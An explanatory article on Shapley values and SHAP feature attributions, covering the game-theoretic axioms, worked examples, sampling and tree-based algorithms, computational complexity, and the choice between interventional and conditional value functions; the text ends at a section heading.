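# Shapley values and SHAP as explanations of machine-learning models, and as evidence of reasoning bias in language models

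## What is a Shapley value?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a total among the parties who produced it together. It comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups can achieve by cooperating and how their members can share the proceeds. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953, and economists have since used it to apportion profits, costs and voting power.

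Machine-learning researchers use the same rule to divide credit for a trained model's prediction among the pieces of information the model was given. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is well-known software for doing this. Since 2024, some researchers have applied the rule to the words in prompts given to language models. They take the results as evidence that the models have human-like reasoning biases, such as the framing effect (choosing differently when the same facts are worded differently) and the anchoring effect (making an estimate closer to a number mentioned beforehand). Whether the results support that conclusion depends a good deal on what a Shapley value is, which a small example can show.

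### Players, coalitions and marginal contributions

In *Advances in Value Theory*, Hart (1990) describes a game as a finite set N of players and a function v that assigns every coalition S a number v(S), which is the coalition's worth. A coalition is any selection of the players, from none to all. The empty coalition is worth nothing, so v(∅) = 0. Game theorists call v the characteristic function, but its usual name in machine learning is the value function.

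Suppose that three people, A, B and C, can work alone or together, and that their earnings are as follows (v(AB) is short for the worth of A and B together):

v(A) = 4, v(B) = 2, v(C) = 0, v(AB) = 10, v(AC) = 4, v(BC) = 2, v(ABC) = 10.

Adding C to a group never increases what it earns. A earns 4 alone and B earns 2 alone, but together they earn 10. How should the three of them split the 10?

If each person is paid what they could earn alone, the payments are 4, 2 and 0, which leaves 4 of the group's 10 undistributed. If each person is instead paid what the group would lose without them, A gets 8, because the group's earnings would fall from 10 to 2, and B gets 6, because they would fall from 10 to 4. These payments total 14, but the group has only 10. Economists have long liked the principle behind the second scheme, but as Hart points out, such payments do not in general add up to the total.

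Both schemes give each player their marginal contribution, which is the change in the total when that player joins a given coalition. For player i and coalition S, this is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The schemes differ in which coalition they use. A contributes 4 alone and 8 when joining B, and nothing in the game makes either figure the correct one.

### The average over orders

Shapley's solution was to use every order in which the players could join. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines the value with a small probability model. The players line up in a random order, with every order equally likely, and join one at a time. A player's value is the expected amount they add to the group already there. Three players can line up in six ways.

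| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The Shapley values are 6 for A, 4 for B and 0 for C. A adds 4 when it joins before B and 8 when it joins after B, so its value of 6 is an average, and A doesn't add exactly 6 in any order. The values would also be 6, 4 and 0 in a game where A always added 6 and B always added 4, whoever else was present. Shapley values alone therefore cannot distinguish the two games.

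For n players the calculation reads

φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) × Σ ( v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ),

where φᵢ(v) is the Shapley value of player i, the sum runs over all n! orders, and P is the set of players who come before i in the order at hand. (The factorial n! is the number of ways to arrange n things, so 3! = 6.)

Most papers print a second formula, which looks less friendly:

φᵢ(v) = Σ ( s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ).

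Here the sum runs over all coalitions S that exclude player i, and s is the number of players in S. The two formulas agree because i's marginal contribution depends only on which players arrived before i, not on the order in which they arrived or the order of those who come after. The members of S can arrive before i in s! different orders, and the remaining players can arrive after i in (n − s − 1)! orders. So S is the set of players before i in exactly s! (n − s − 1)! of the n! orders, and the fraction in the formula is the share of orders with this property.

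In the example, nobody precedes A in two of the six orders, B alone does in one, C alone in one, and both do in two. The weights are therefore 2/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/6, and A's value is

(2/6 × 4) + (1/6 × 8) + (1/6 × 4) + (2/6 × 8) = 36/6 = 6.

The second formula requires the worth of every coalition, and n players form 2ⁿ coalitions, which is eight for three players and over a million for twenty. In their survey of methods for dividing up predictions, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) put the practical limit of exact calculation at about twenty players. Beyond that, the first formula is more convenient because one can estimate the average from a random sample of orders.

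### The four axioms

The case for averaging over orders rests on a theorem. Mathematicians start from a list of axioms, usually four, which are properties that a fair division ought to have. They then prove that averaging over orders is the only rule that has them all.

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the total, Σ φᵢ(v) = v(N). Every row of the table above sums to 10, so the averages must too.
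- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
- Dummy player: someone who never adds anything gets nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0. C is such a player.
- Additivity: if the same players take part in two games, v and w, their credits in the combined game are the sums of their credits in the separate ones, φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

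In *A value for n-person games*, Shapley (1953) proved that three axioms determine the value uniquely. *The Shapley Value* (Narahari, 2012) lists them as symmetry, linearity (a version of additivity) and a "carrier" axiom. A carrier is a set of players that includes everyone who has any influence on the totals, and the axiom requires its members to share the whole total. This axiom implies both efficiency and the dummy-player property, so Shapley's list is shorter than those that state the two separately.

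To illustrate the proof, we can split the example game into three simpler ones. A group earns 4 in the first game if it includes A, 2 in the second if it includes B, and 4 in the third if it includes both. In each game, all other groups earn nothing. Adding a group's earnings across the three games gives its figure in the original list. The pair AB, for instance, gets 4 + 2 + 4 = 10.

The four axioms determine each player's credit in each piece. In the first game, B and C are dummies, so A must receive the whole 4. In the second, B must receive the whole 2. In the third, C is a dummy and A and B have identical roles, so symmetry and efficiency force a split of 2 and 2. By additivity, A's credit in the full game must be 4 + 2 = 6 and B's must be 2 + 2 = 4. The general proof works the same way, because every game breaks down into pieces of this kind in exactly one way.

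Half of B's 4 is money that B can earn alone. The other half is B's share of a surplus that exists only when A and B are both present. The even split of that surplus follows from symmetry, not from any finding about which of the two did more to create it.

Additivity is the axiom with the least obvious connection to fairness, and it has critics, but rejecting it alone is not enough to justify a different division. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, replaced both additivity and the dummy-player axiom with a single condition: if a player's marginal contributions in one game are all at least as large as in another, the player's credit must be at least as large too. The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies this condition along with symmetry and efficiency.

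A related worry is that additivity compares the game at hand with hypothetical games. Hart notes that the usual proofs must consider large classes of games together. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that a smaller class is enough. For any given game, the axioms need only be applied to games built by adding and subtracting its subgames, where a subgame is the same game restricted to some of its players.

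### Unique for a given game

All these theorems assume that v, the worth of every coalition, has already been specified. They establish that only one division of that worth satisfies the axioms, but not whether v assigns the right numbers to the coalitions.

Suppose instead that A earns 0 alone and B earns 6 alone, while all three players still earn 10 together and C still adds nothing. A now adds 0 when it joins before B and 4 when it joins after B, for an average of 2, and B's average rises to 8. The credits for A and B have changed from 6 and 4 to 2 and 8 even though the total is the same, and each division satisfies every axiom for its own game.

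Shapley acknowledged this dependence. The 1953 paper lists among its inherited assumptions that the characteristic function represents the game adequately. The 1967 paper describes cases in which it does not, such as when the players have no money or other common currency for paying one another.

The 1967 paper also gives an example that shows a limit on what a value can reveal. Some traders own right gloves and others own left gloves. A pair sells for a dollar, and an odd glove is worthless. If there is one more right glove than left, competition should drive the price of right gloves to zero. But the owners of right gloves might persuade two of their group to leave the market, which would put left gloves in surplus. Shapley observes that the value takes no direct account of "such details of process", though it does reflect the bargaining strength that makes this manoeuvre possible. The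 formula's only input is the list of totals, so two games with the same totals get the same values, even if the players arrived at those totals differently.

### From players to features and words

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose internal settings a computer has adjusted to fit a large number of examples. A bank might use one that takes an applicant's income, debts and years in the current job and returns the probability of default. Each of those inputs is called a feature. A large model can have billions of settings, and reading them does not explain why a particular applicant got a high probability of default. The applicant would want to know why, as would a regulator who suspects the model is using postcode as a proxy for ethnicity, or an engineer who suspects a fault in the data.

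Such people ask which features mattered and by how much, as Sarpong and Commey put it. An attribution is a number that credits part of the model's output to one part of its input. To get attributions from Shapley's rule, we treat the features as the players and the prediction as what they jointly produce. The total to divide is usually the difference between the prediction for this applicant and the prediction for some reference, which is the input the model receives when every player is absent. If the model gives this applicant a 30 per cent risk and the reference a 10 per cent risk, there are 20 percentage points to divide among the features.

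The analogy with A, B and C is imperfect because we can watch A and C work without B and count the money, whereas a lending model generally expects an entry for every feature. Someone has to decide what to enter for income when it is "absent", and that decision helps to determine the value function v. Sarpong and Commey say the value function is often the most consequential choice in the whole procedure, and they use a tiny model to show how much the reference, the set of values entered for absent features, can affect the credits. The model multiplies two numbers, both of which happen to be 1, so the output is 1. If absent numbers are replaced by 0, the output is 0 unless both features are present, and each gets a credit of ½. If the reference is instead 1 for the first number and 0 for the second, adding the first feature never changes the output, so the second gets all the credit, even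 though the model and its prediction are the same as before.

A language model is a machine-learning model that works on text. It processes text in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and these probabilities add up to 1. A chatbot writes by choosing a token based on those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating the process with the longer text.

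A language model's reply is a string of words, which has no obvious way to be divided into shares, but the probability of a token is a number and can serve as the total. Suppose that a prompt describes an operation that 90 per cent of patients survive and asks whether to go ahead, and that the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 as the next token. A researcher can treat the words of the prompt as players and compute how much of the difference between 0.8 and some reference probability to attribute to the word "survive". The word's marginal contribution is the change in the probability of "Yes" when "survive" is added to some selection of the prompt's other words, and its Shapley value is the average of those changes over every order in which the words could be added.

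## How does SHAP explain a model's prediction?

The procedure for crediting words in a prompt comes from methods for tabular data, the best known of which is SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP as a common framework for several existing techniques. Statisticians had already been averaging over orderings of variables for thirty years, though at first they used the averages to divide a total other than a model's prediction.

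### From the fit of a regression to a single prediction

A regression is a formula for predicting one quantity from several others, such as wages from age and work experience. Its R² is the share of the variation in wages that the formula accounts for. Suppose experience alone accounts for 40 per cent of the variation, age alone for 30 per cent, and the two together for 50 per cent. Older people tend to have more experience, so the two variables carry some of the same information about wages. Adding experience to the formula raises R² by 40 percentage points if it goes in first, but by only 20 if age is already there.

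In *Relative Importance by Averaging Over Orderings* (1987), William Kruskal proposed averaging a variable's importance over every order in which the variables could enter the model. Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin connected this to game theory in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* (2001), treating the variables as players and R² as the total to be divided among them. In the example, experience gets 30 points, the average of 40 and 20, and age gets 20 points, the average of 30 and 10.

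This approach requires a new regression for every subset of the variables. One can also apply it to a single person's prediction by comparing a model trained with a feature to one trained without it. But a bank that wants to explain one particular model learns little from other models. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) object in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that the retrained models are unrelated to the original, and that training so many of them takes a lot of computation.

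In work published in 2010 and 2014, Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko used a single trained model and simulated a feature's absence by replacing its value with values sampled from the data. They also sampled feature orders instead of going through all of them. In 2016, Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick independently developed nearly the same sampling method as part of Quantitative Input Influence, a framework for making algorithmic decisions more transparent.

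### The 2017 framework

Lundberg and Lee start from the idea that an explanation of a prediction is itself a model, only a simpler one. Their explanation model has one switch per feature, set to 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and it adds up credits:

g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ.

Here zᵢ is the switch for feature i, φᵢ is that feature's attribution, and φ₀ is a constant. A separate rule converts the switches into an input that the original model can process. In an image, for example, switching off a patch might mean replacing it with the average of its neighbours.

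Lundberg and Lee found that six existing methods produce explanations of this form. Three are the game-theoretic methods above: Lipovetsky and Conklin's, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's, and Quantitative Input Influence. A fourth, LIME, runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The other two are for neural networks, which are built from layers of simple units. DeepLIFT compares the network's output with its output for a reference input and works back through the layers to divide the difference among the features. Layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to DeepLIFT with every unit's reference activity fixed at zero.

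The six methods give explanations of the same form but assign different credits, so Lundberg and Lee propose three properties that the credits should have.

- Local accuracy: with every feature present, the explanation model matches the prediction, f(x) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ. This is the efficiency axiom in a new setting.
- Missingness: a feature that is already absent from the input being explained gets no credit.
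- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition, the feature's credit must not fall. This is essentially the condition that Young used in place of additivity.

By their theorem, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's designers chose its weights by rule of thumb, so it must violate local accuracy or consistency in some cases.

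The theorem needs symmetry as a fourth property to make the Shapley values the only solution. Lundberg and Lee leave it out as redundant here, but the three properties as printed also allow other rules. Suppose a rule always adds the players in the order A, B, C and credits each with what they contribute on joining. In the game from the previous section, where A and B earn 4 and 2 alone and 10 together, the credits are 4, 6 and 0, which add up to the total. The rule is also consistent, because a change in the game that raises all of A's marginal contributions also raises the one the rule uses. Symmetry excludes this rule because it could give two players with identical roles different credit depending on their place in the order. Young's theorem includes symmetry, and so does *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016), the workshop paper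 that preceded SHAP.

The theorem also leaves the value function open. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values as the Shapley values of an expected output:

v(S) = E[ f(z) | z_S = x_S ].

The worth of a coalition S is the model's average output over inputs that share this input's values for the features in S. With no features present, v is the model's average prediction, which Lundberg and Lee call the base value. Averages over matching inputs are hard to estimate, because few or no rows in a dataset may match the applicant on several features at once. Lundberg and Lee therefore suggest treating the features as independent and filling in the absent ones from the data without regard to the present ones. This can change the credits when features are correlated.

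### The linear case

For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley formula reduces to one multiplication per feature. Let the model be

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ,

and write μᵢ for the average of feature i. When feature i is absent, its term in the expected output is wᵢμᵢ. When it is present, the term is wᵢxᵢ. None of the other terms change, so the feature's marginal contribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) whichever features are already there. The average over orders is an average of identical numbers, and

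φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ).

Suppose a bank's model predicts the risk of default, in per cent, as 20 − 0.4 × income + 0.8 × debts − 1 × years in the job, with income and debts in thousands of pounds. The average applicant earns £50,000, owes £20,000 and has been in the job for 6 years, which gives a risk of 10 per cent. We want to explain the prediction for an applicant who earns £25,000, owes £35,000 and has been in the job for 8 years, which gives a risk of 30 per cent.

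| Feature | Weight | Value minus mean | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.4 | 25 − 50 = −25 | +10 |
| Debts | +0.8 | 35 − 20 = +15 | +12 |
| Years in job | −1 | 8 − 6 = +2 | −2 |
| Total | | | +20 |

The credits add up to the 20-point difference between the average prediction and this one. The income credit is for having an income of 25 instead of the average of 50. It is positive because lower income raises risk in this model.

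The constant φ₀ has to be the average prediction, 10. For linear models, Lundberg and Lee give it as the intercept b, which is 20 here. The explanation would then add up to 40 instead of the prediction, 30, which contradicts their local accuracy property.

### Comparisons with human judgement

Lundberg and Lee argued that a good explanation should agree with the one people give when they understand the model. They tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, with two models simple enough to describe in a short story.

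Lundberg and Lee report that when people divided credit themselves, their answers agreed much more with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. Thirty people divided a sickness score between two symptoms, fever and cough. The score was 5 for a patient with only one symptom, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1, the average of adding 5 if it comes first and subtracting 3 if it comes second. Another 52 people divided a prize among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The group won a dollar for each correct answer by its best member, and the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0 dollars.

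The comparison uses the most common answer in each group and doesn't measure how widely opinions varied. Participants also knew all the payoffs and only had to divide a total. Their answers are evidence that, in two small games, Shapley's division resembles ordinary ideas of fair credit. Testing whether SHAP helps anyone understand or predict a model with fifty features would need a different experiment.

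In a third test, Lundberg and Lee used a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. They erased the 20 per cent of pixels that, according to each method, would do most to turn an 8 into a 3. They then measured the change in the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two digits' probabilities. Over 20 images, methods that approximate Shapley values more closely performed better.

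### Sampling orders

Outside special cases such as linear models, an exact calculation has to go through every coalition, and thirty features form over a billion. If the worth of each coalition is an average over 100 rows of data, the computer has to run the model over 100 billion times to explain one prediction. The simplest remedy is to sample orders:

1. Put the features in a random order and pick a random row of data as the reference.
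2. Run the model on the reference row.
3. Replace the reference values with the applicant's own, one feature at a time in the chosen order. Run the model after each replacement and record the change in its output.
4. Repeat with new orders and new reference rows, and average the changes recorded for each feature.

One pass takes n + 1 runs of the model. The changes in a pass add up to the applicant's prediction minus the reference row's, so the estimates have the efficiency property (relative to the sampled rows) for any number of passes.

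The estimates are correct on average but vary from one set of orders to the next. If the changes recorded for a feature have standard deviation s, the standard error of an estimate from m orders is about s/√m. Player A in the earlier game adds 4 or 8 with equal probability, so s is 2. With 100 orders, the standard error is 0.2, so about 95 per cent of estimates fall within 0.4 of the true value, 6. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes 10,000 orders. In a linear model with a single fixed reference, s is zero, so one order is enough.

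Two refinements make better use of the same number of runs. Antithetic sampling follows each order with its reverse. A joins before B in one and after B in the other, so a single pair of orders gives exactly 6. The result is exact here because only two players interact. With larger interacting groups, some error remains. Adaptive sampling uses more of the runs on the features whose contributions vary most.

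### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP reaches the same values through regression. The algorithm looks for the credits φᵢ whose sums best match the worths of the coalitions, where "best" means the smallest weighted total of squared errors. For M features, a coalition of size s has the weight

(M − 1) / ( C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ),

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. Lundberg and Lee call this the Shapley kernel. With four features, the weights are:

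- 3 / (4 × 1 × 3) = 0.25 for each coalition of one feature,
- 3 / (6 × 2 × 2) = 0.125 for each coalition of two,
- 3 / (4 × 3 × 1) = 0.25 for each coalition of three.

The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite. The fit must therefore be exact for both coalitions, which means that φ₀ equals the base value and the credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value.

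In the game with A, B and C, the formula gives all six intermediate coalitions a weight of 1/3. The regression divides 10 among the players so that the sums of the shares in each coalition are as close as possible to the coalitions' actual worths. The best division gives 6 to A, 4 to B and 0 to C.

| Coalition | Actual worth | Sum of credits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
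| A and B | 10 | 10 |
| A and C | 4 | 6 |
| B and C | 2 | 4 |
| All three | 10 | 10 |

These are the Shapley values. The explanation model is exact for the full coalition, as local accuracy requires, but when only one of A and B is present, it gives that player 2 too much. Because the model only adds up separate credits for each player, even the best fit can't represent a surplus that depends on both A and B.

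With many features, Kernel SHAP evaluates a random sample of coalitions and fits the regression to those. Lundberg and Lee compared it with order sampling and LIME on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used 3 of its 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times at every sample size. Using a regression that favours small coefficients, Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs of the model than order sampling to reach the same accuracy. LIME's credits could differ considerably from the Shapley values, and in Lundberg and Lee's 2016 version of the experiment some had the opposite sign.

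In later tests, the most efficient sampling method depended on the dataset. Chen and colleagues used three datasets with 10, 79 and 280 features and models for which they could calculate the exact answer. An antithetic version of Kernel SHAP was the most efficient on the two smaller datasets, but adaptive methods that estimate one feature at a time did better on the largest. They suspected that many of the 280 features hardly mattered and that adaptive sampling saved computation by skipping them. Consistent with this explanation, the adaptive methods' performance declined least when they added 100 useless features to the smallest dataset.

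### Tree SHAP, Deep SHAP and FastSHAP

Order sampling and Kernel SHAP need only the model's outputs, so they work for any model. Other algorithms run faster by using a model's internal structure.

Tree SHAP works on decision trees and models that add up the outputs of many trees. A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether income is below 30, until the input reaches a leaf, an endpoint that holds a prediction. Only the features tested on the way to a leaf affect whether an input reaches it, so the algorithm can treat each leaf as a small game among those features and compute its Shapley values exactly. Because Shapley values are additive, the algorithm can then add up the results over all leaves and trees.

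Tree SHAP has two versions. Interventional Tree SHAP fills in absent features from a set of background rows and gives exact values for that set without sampling coalitions. Its running time grows with the number of background rows. Path-dependent Tree SHAP needs no background rows. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. This assumes that the shares approximate the averages in Lundberg and Lee's definition, but Chen and colleagues point out that the approximation is imperfect.

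Both versions have since become faster. The original path-dependent algorithm takes time per prediction and tree that grows with the number of leaves times the square of the tree's depth. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduced this to leaves times depth. According to *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), the SHAP software package limits the interventional version to 100 background rows. The paper's own algorithm processes the background rows and the rows to be explained separately, so the amount of computation no longer depends on the product of their numbers. It requires a one-off computation that grows exponentially with depth, which is manageable for the trees of depth 6 in the paper's experiments.

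Deep SHAP explains neural networks as DeepLIFT does, but uses Shapley values for the network's components. It replaces each non-linear unit with a straight line between the unit's reference state and its actual state, then multiplies the slopes back through the layers. This takes little more time than running the network, but the result is approximate. For example, a unit might output 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. If both features change from a reference value of 0 to an actual value of 1, the sum inside the unit rises by 3, from −1 to 2, while the output rises by 2, from 0 to 2. The slope is therefore 2/3, and the credits are 4/3 for x₁ and 2/3 for x₂. The exact Shapley values are 3/2 and 1/2, because x₁ adds 1 to the output if it changes first and 2 if it changes second. Such errors can build up over many layers.

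FastSHAP trains a network, the explainer, to produce the credits directly. Training adjusts the explainer to reduce, across many inputs, the same weighted squared error that Kernel SHAP minimises for one input. A separate network, trained to imitate the original model when some features are hidden, supplies the worths of the coalitions. A perfectly trained explainer would output exact Shapley values in a single step, but real ones are imperfect and their outputs differ between training runs. FastSHAP makes most sense for someone who has many predictions to explain and can train the networks beforehand.

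### How hard is the exact calculation?

Tree SHAP avoids going through all 2ⁿ coalitions. Complexity theorists have asked which models make this possible. They call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proved that, with independent features, computing SHAP values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. The credits sum to the prediction minus the average output, so anyone who has the credits and the prediction can work out the average. The paper also proved the converse, that a fast way to compute averages gives a fast way to compute SHAP values. Linear regression and decision trees have a fast way to compute averages. For logistic regression (a linear formula converted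 into a probability) and for neural networks with a similar S-shaped function in their units, the problem is #P-hard. #P is a class of counting problems, such as finding how many solutions a puzzle has. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) notes that computer scientists generally regard it as significantly harder than NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, make the link with counting explicit. Take a model with n yes-or-no features that either accepts or rejects, and let every combination of features be equally likely. The number of combinations that the model accepts is then

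2ⁿ × ( f(x) − Σ φᵢ ).

If a model accepts when at least one of two features is "yes", its average prediction over the four possible combinations is 3/4. For an input with both features at "yes", the prediction is 1, so the credits sum to 1/4. Subtracting that sum from the prediction and multiplying by 4 gives 3, the number of combinations the model accepts. A fast algorithm for SHAP values would therefore also give a fast way to count accepted combinations.

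Approximating SHAP values can be hard too. Arenas and colleagues studied rules that accept an input if it meets every condition on at least one of several lists. They proved that no efficient algorithm can estimate SHAP values to within a fixed percentage, with high probability, for all such rules, unless NP and RP, two classes of problems that experts believe to be different, are the same. This is consistent with the standard error of order sampling, which is an absolute error. If a feature's true credit is one in a billion, an estimate of zero is very close in absolute terms but off by 100 per cent. In the proof, a feature's credit is zero if a certain rule accepts every input and positive otherwise, so an algorithm with a percentage guarantee would have to distinguish zero from any positive number, however small.

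How hard SHAP values are to compute also depends on how the value function fills in absent features. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that for decision trees and sums of trees, the interventional version takes polynomial time even when the features are dependent in fairly complicated ways. The version with conditional averages is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) when the averages come from an actual dataset. For neural networks, the paper proves that the computation is hard even with the simplest value function, which fills in absent features from a single fixed reference.

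These results depend on assumptions such as P ≠ NP, the unproven claim that some problems with easily checked solutions have no polynomial-time algorithm. None of the results relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, requires exponential time. An algorithm can be far slower than polynomial time and still be faster than exponential time.

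The problem is hard in the worst case, but particular networks may be easier. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) compute upper and lower limits guaranteed to contain the exact value. Their algorithm divides the coalitions into groups, finds limits on the feature's marginal contribution within each group, and splits groups further until the limits are close enough. In the game with A, B and C, player A's contribution lies between 4 and 8 over all coalitions. Splitting the coalitions by whether B is present gives one group in which A always adds 4 and another in which A always adds 8. Each group has half the weight, so A's value must be 6. The algorithm handles far larger sets of coalitions than earlier exact methods for neural networks, though its running time can still be exponential. Researchers can also check estimates against its results, which they could previously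 do only for very small networks or simpler types of model.

### Reading a SHAP plot

Most users see SHAP values as a plot. The 2016 workshop paper introduced a design in which a prediction starts at the base value and coloured bars move it along a scale. Red bars raise it, blue bars lower it, and each bar's length shows the size of the credit. For the loan applicant above, the plot would start at 10 per cent. Red bars of 10 points for income and 12 for debts, and a blue bar of 2 for years in the job, would bring the prediction to 30 per cent.

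Turning such plots on their side and stacking many of them gives an overview of a dataset. Lundberg and Lee did this for a model of 2,000 trees that predicted from census data whether a person earned over $50,000 a year. Marital status was the most powerful predictor. They took this as a sign that many people had reported their joint income with a spouse instead of their own, which a user of the model would want to know.

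SHAP is still one of the standard tools for explaining predictions. Boetius and colleagues describe it in 2026 as widely used, and Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that both industry and academia rely on it. Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes Shapley values also state how they filled in absent features, which background data and algorithm they used, and whether the estimates had converged. The bars don't show any of this, so a bar of 10 points looks the same whether the algorithm calculated it exactly or estimated it from a few dozen feature orders.

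## What does it mean to leave a feature out?

A lending model still needs a number for income when the Shapley calculation leaves income out. Researchers have three main ways of supplying that number, which can give different Shapley values for the same model and applicant.

### Three value functions

The simplest choice is a single fixed reference, r. Absent features take their values from r, so the worth of a coalition S is

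v(S) = f(x_S, r_rest),

the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the resulting credits Baseline Shapley.

The interventional value function averages over many references:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ].

Here X_rest comes from a row drawn at random from the data, regardless of the values of the features in S. Many papers call this version "marginal".

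The conditional value function, which Lundberg and Lee use to define SHAP, averages only over inputs that match the applicant on every feature in S. Some papers call it "observational".

If an applicant earns £25,000 and only income is present, the interventional calculation fills in debts and years in the job from applicants at every level of income. The conditional calculation fills them in from people who also earn £25,000. If low earners tend to have few years in the job, the conditional worth of income also includes the effect of having few years in the job. When the features are independent, the two calculations give the same result.

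### An input that the model ignores

Suppose a model has two inputs and returns the first, so that f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both have a mean of 0. We want to explain the prediction for an input where both are 1. The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0, which leaves a total of 1 to divide between the two inputs.

| Features present | Interventional worth | Conditional worth |
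|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where x₂ is present alone. The interventional calculation sets x₂ to 1 and draws x₁ from all the data, where its mean is 0. The conditional calculation uses only inputs in which x₂ is 1, and x₁ is also 1 in all of them.

With the interventional worths, x₁ adds 1 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so the credits are 1 and 0. With the conditional worths, whichever feature joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a credit of 0.5, even though the model never uses x₂.

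Weaker dependence has a smaller effect. If the features follow a joint normal distribution with equal spread and correlation ρ, the conditional credits are 1 − ρ/2 and ρ/2. The interventional credits are still 1 and 0.

The dummy-player axiom is about the value function v, not the model f, so the conditional result only appears to violate it. Feature x₂ raises v from 0 to 1 when it joins first, so it is not a dummy in the conditional game. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the same explanation for a similar example with yes-or-no features. They add that we care whether the credits reflect what f depends on.

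### The case for the interventional version

Janzing and colleagues conclude that the conditional version is a mistake. They treat the model as a small causal system in which the inputs cause the output, and they distinguish an applicant's real income from the number someone enters into the program. Entering a different income does not change the applicant's debts. To measure the effect of the income entry, one should therefore set it and leave the other entries with their usual distribution, as the interventional calculation does.

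On this view, Lundberg and Lee should have defined SHAP by their shortcut, which fills in absent features without regard to the present ones, instead of by the conditional average. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of that average.

Sundararajan and Najmi object to the conditional version on practical grounds as well. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten available features. The conditional credits for the other seven were not zero. Someone checking that a model ignores a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude from this that the model uses it.

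They also show that all features get equal credit when the average comes directly from a dataset in which no other row shares any of the applicant's exact values. Once any one feature is present, the applicant's own row is the only match, so the first feature to join gets the whole difference and the others get nothing. Each feature joins first equally often, so for the loan applicant of the previous section, whose credits were 10, 12 and −2 points, each feature would get 6.7 points. Averaging over near matches avoids this, but the credits then depend on how near a match has to be.

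In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) compare four published methods on an invented hiring problem. Of the applicants to a removals company, 50 per cent are men who lift well, 40 per cent are men who don't, and 10 per cent are women who don't. One model recommends every man, and the other recommends only the men who lift well. The table gives the exact credits for a man who lifts well, whom both models recommend with a score of 1.

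| Method | How it fills in absent features | Men-only model: male, lifting | Two-condition model: male, lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP as defined in 2017 | From matching applicants | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.028, 0.472 |
| Kernel SHAP | From all applicants | 0.10, 0 | 0.050, 0.450 |
| Quantitative Input Influence | Each feature separately, from all applicants | 0.10, 0 | 0.075, 0.475 |
| Štrumbelj and Kononenko | Every possible value equally likely | 0.50, 0 | 0.375, 0.375 |

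The conditional credits in the first row make a men-only policy look as if it weighed lifting and being male equally. The interventional methods avoid this, but in the two-condition model Kernel SHAP gives lifting nine times as much credit as being male, even though the model treats the two conditions identically. This happens because most applicants are men, so being male barely distinguishes this applicant from the average.

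### The case for the conditional version

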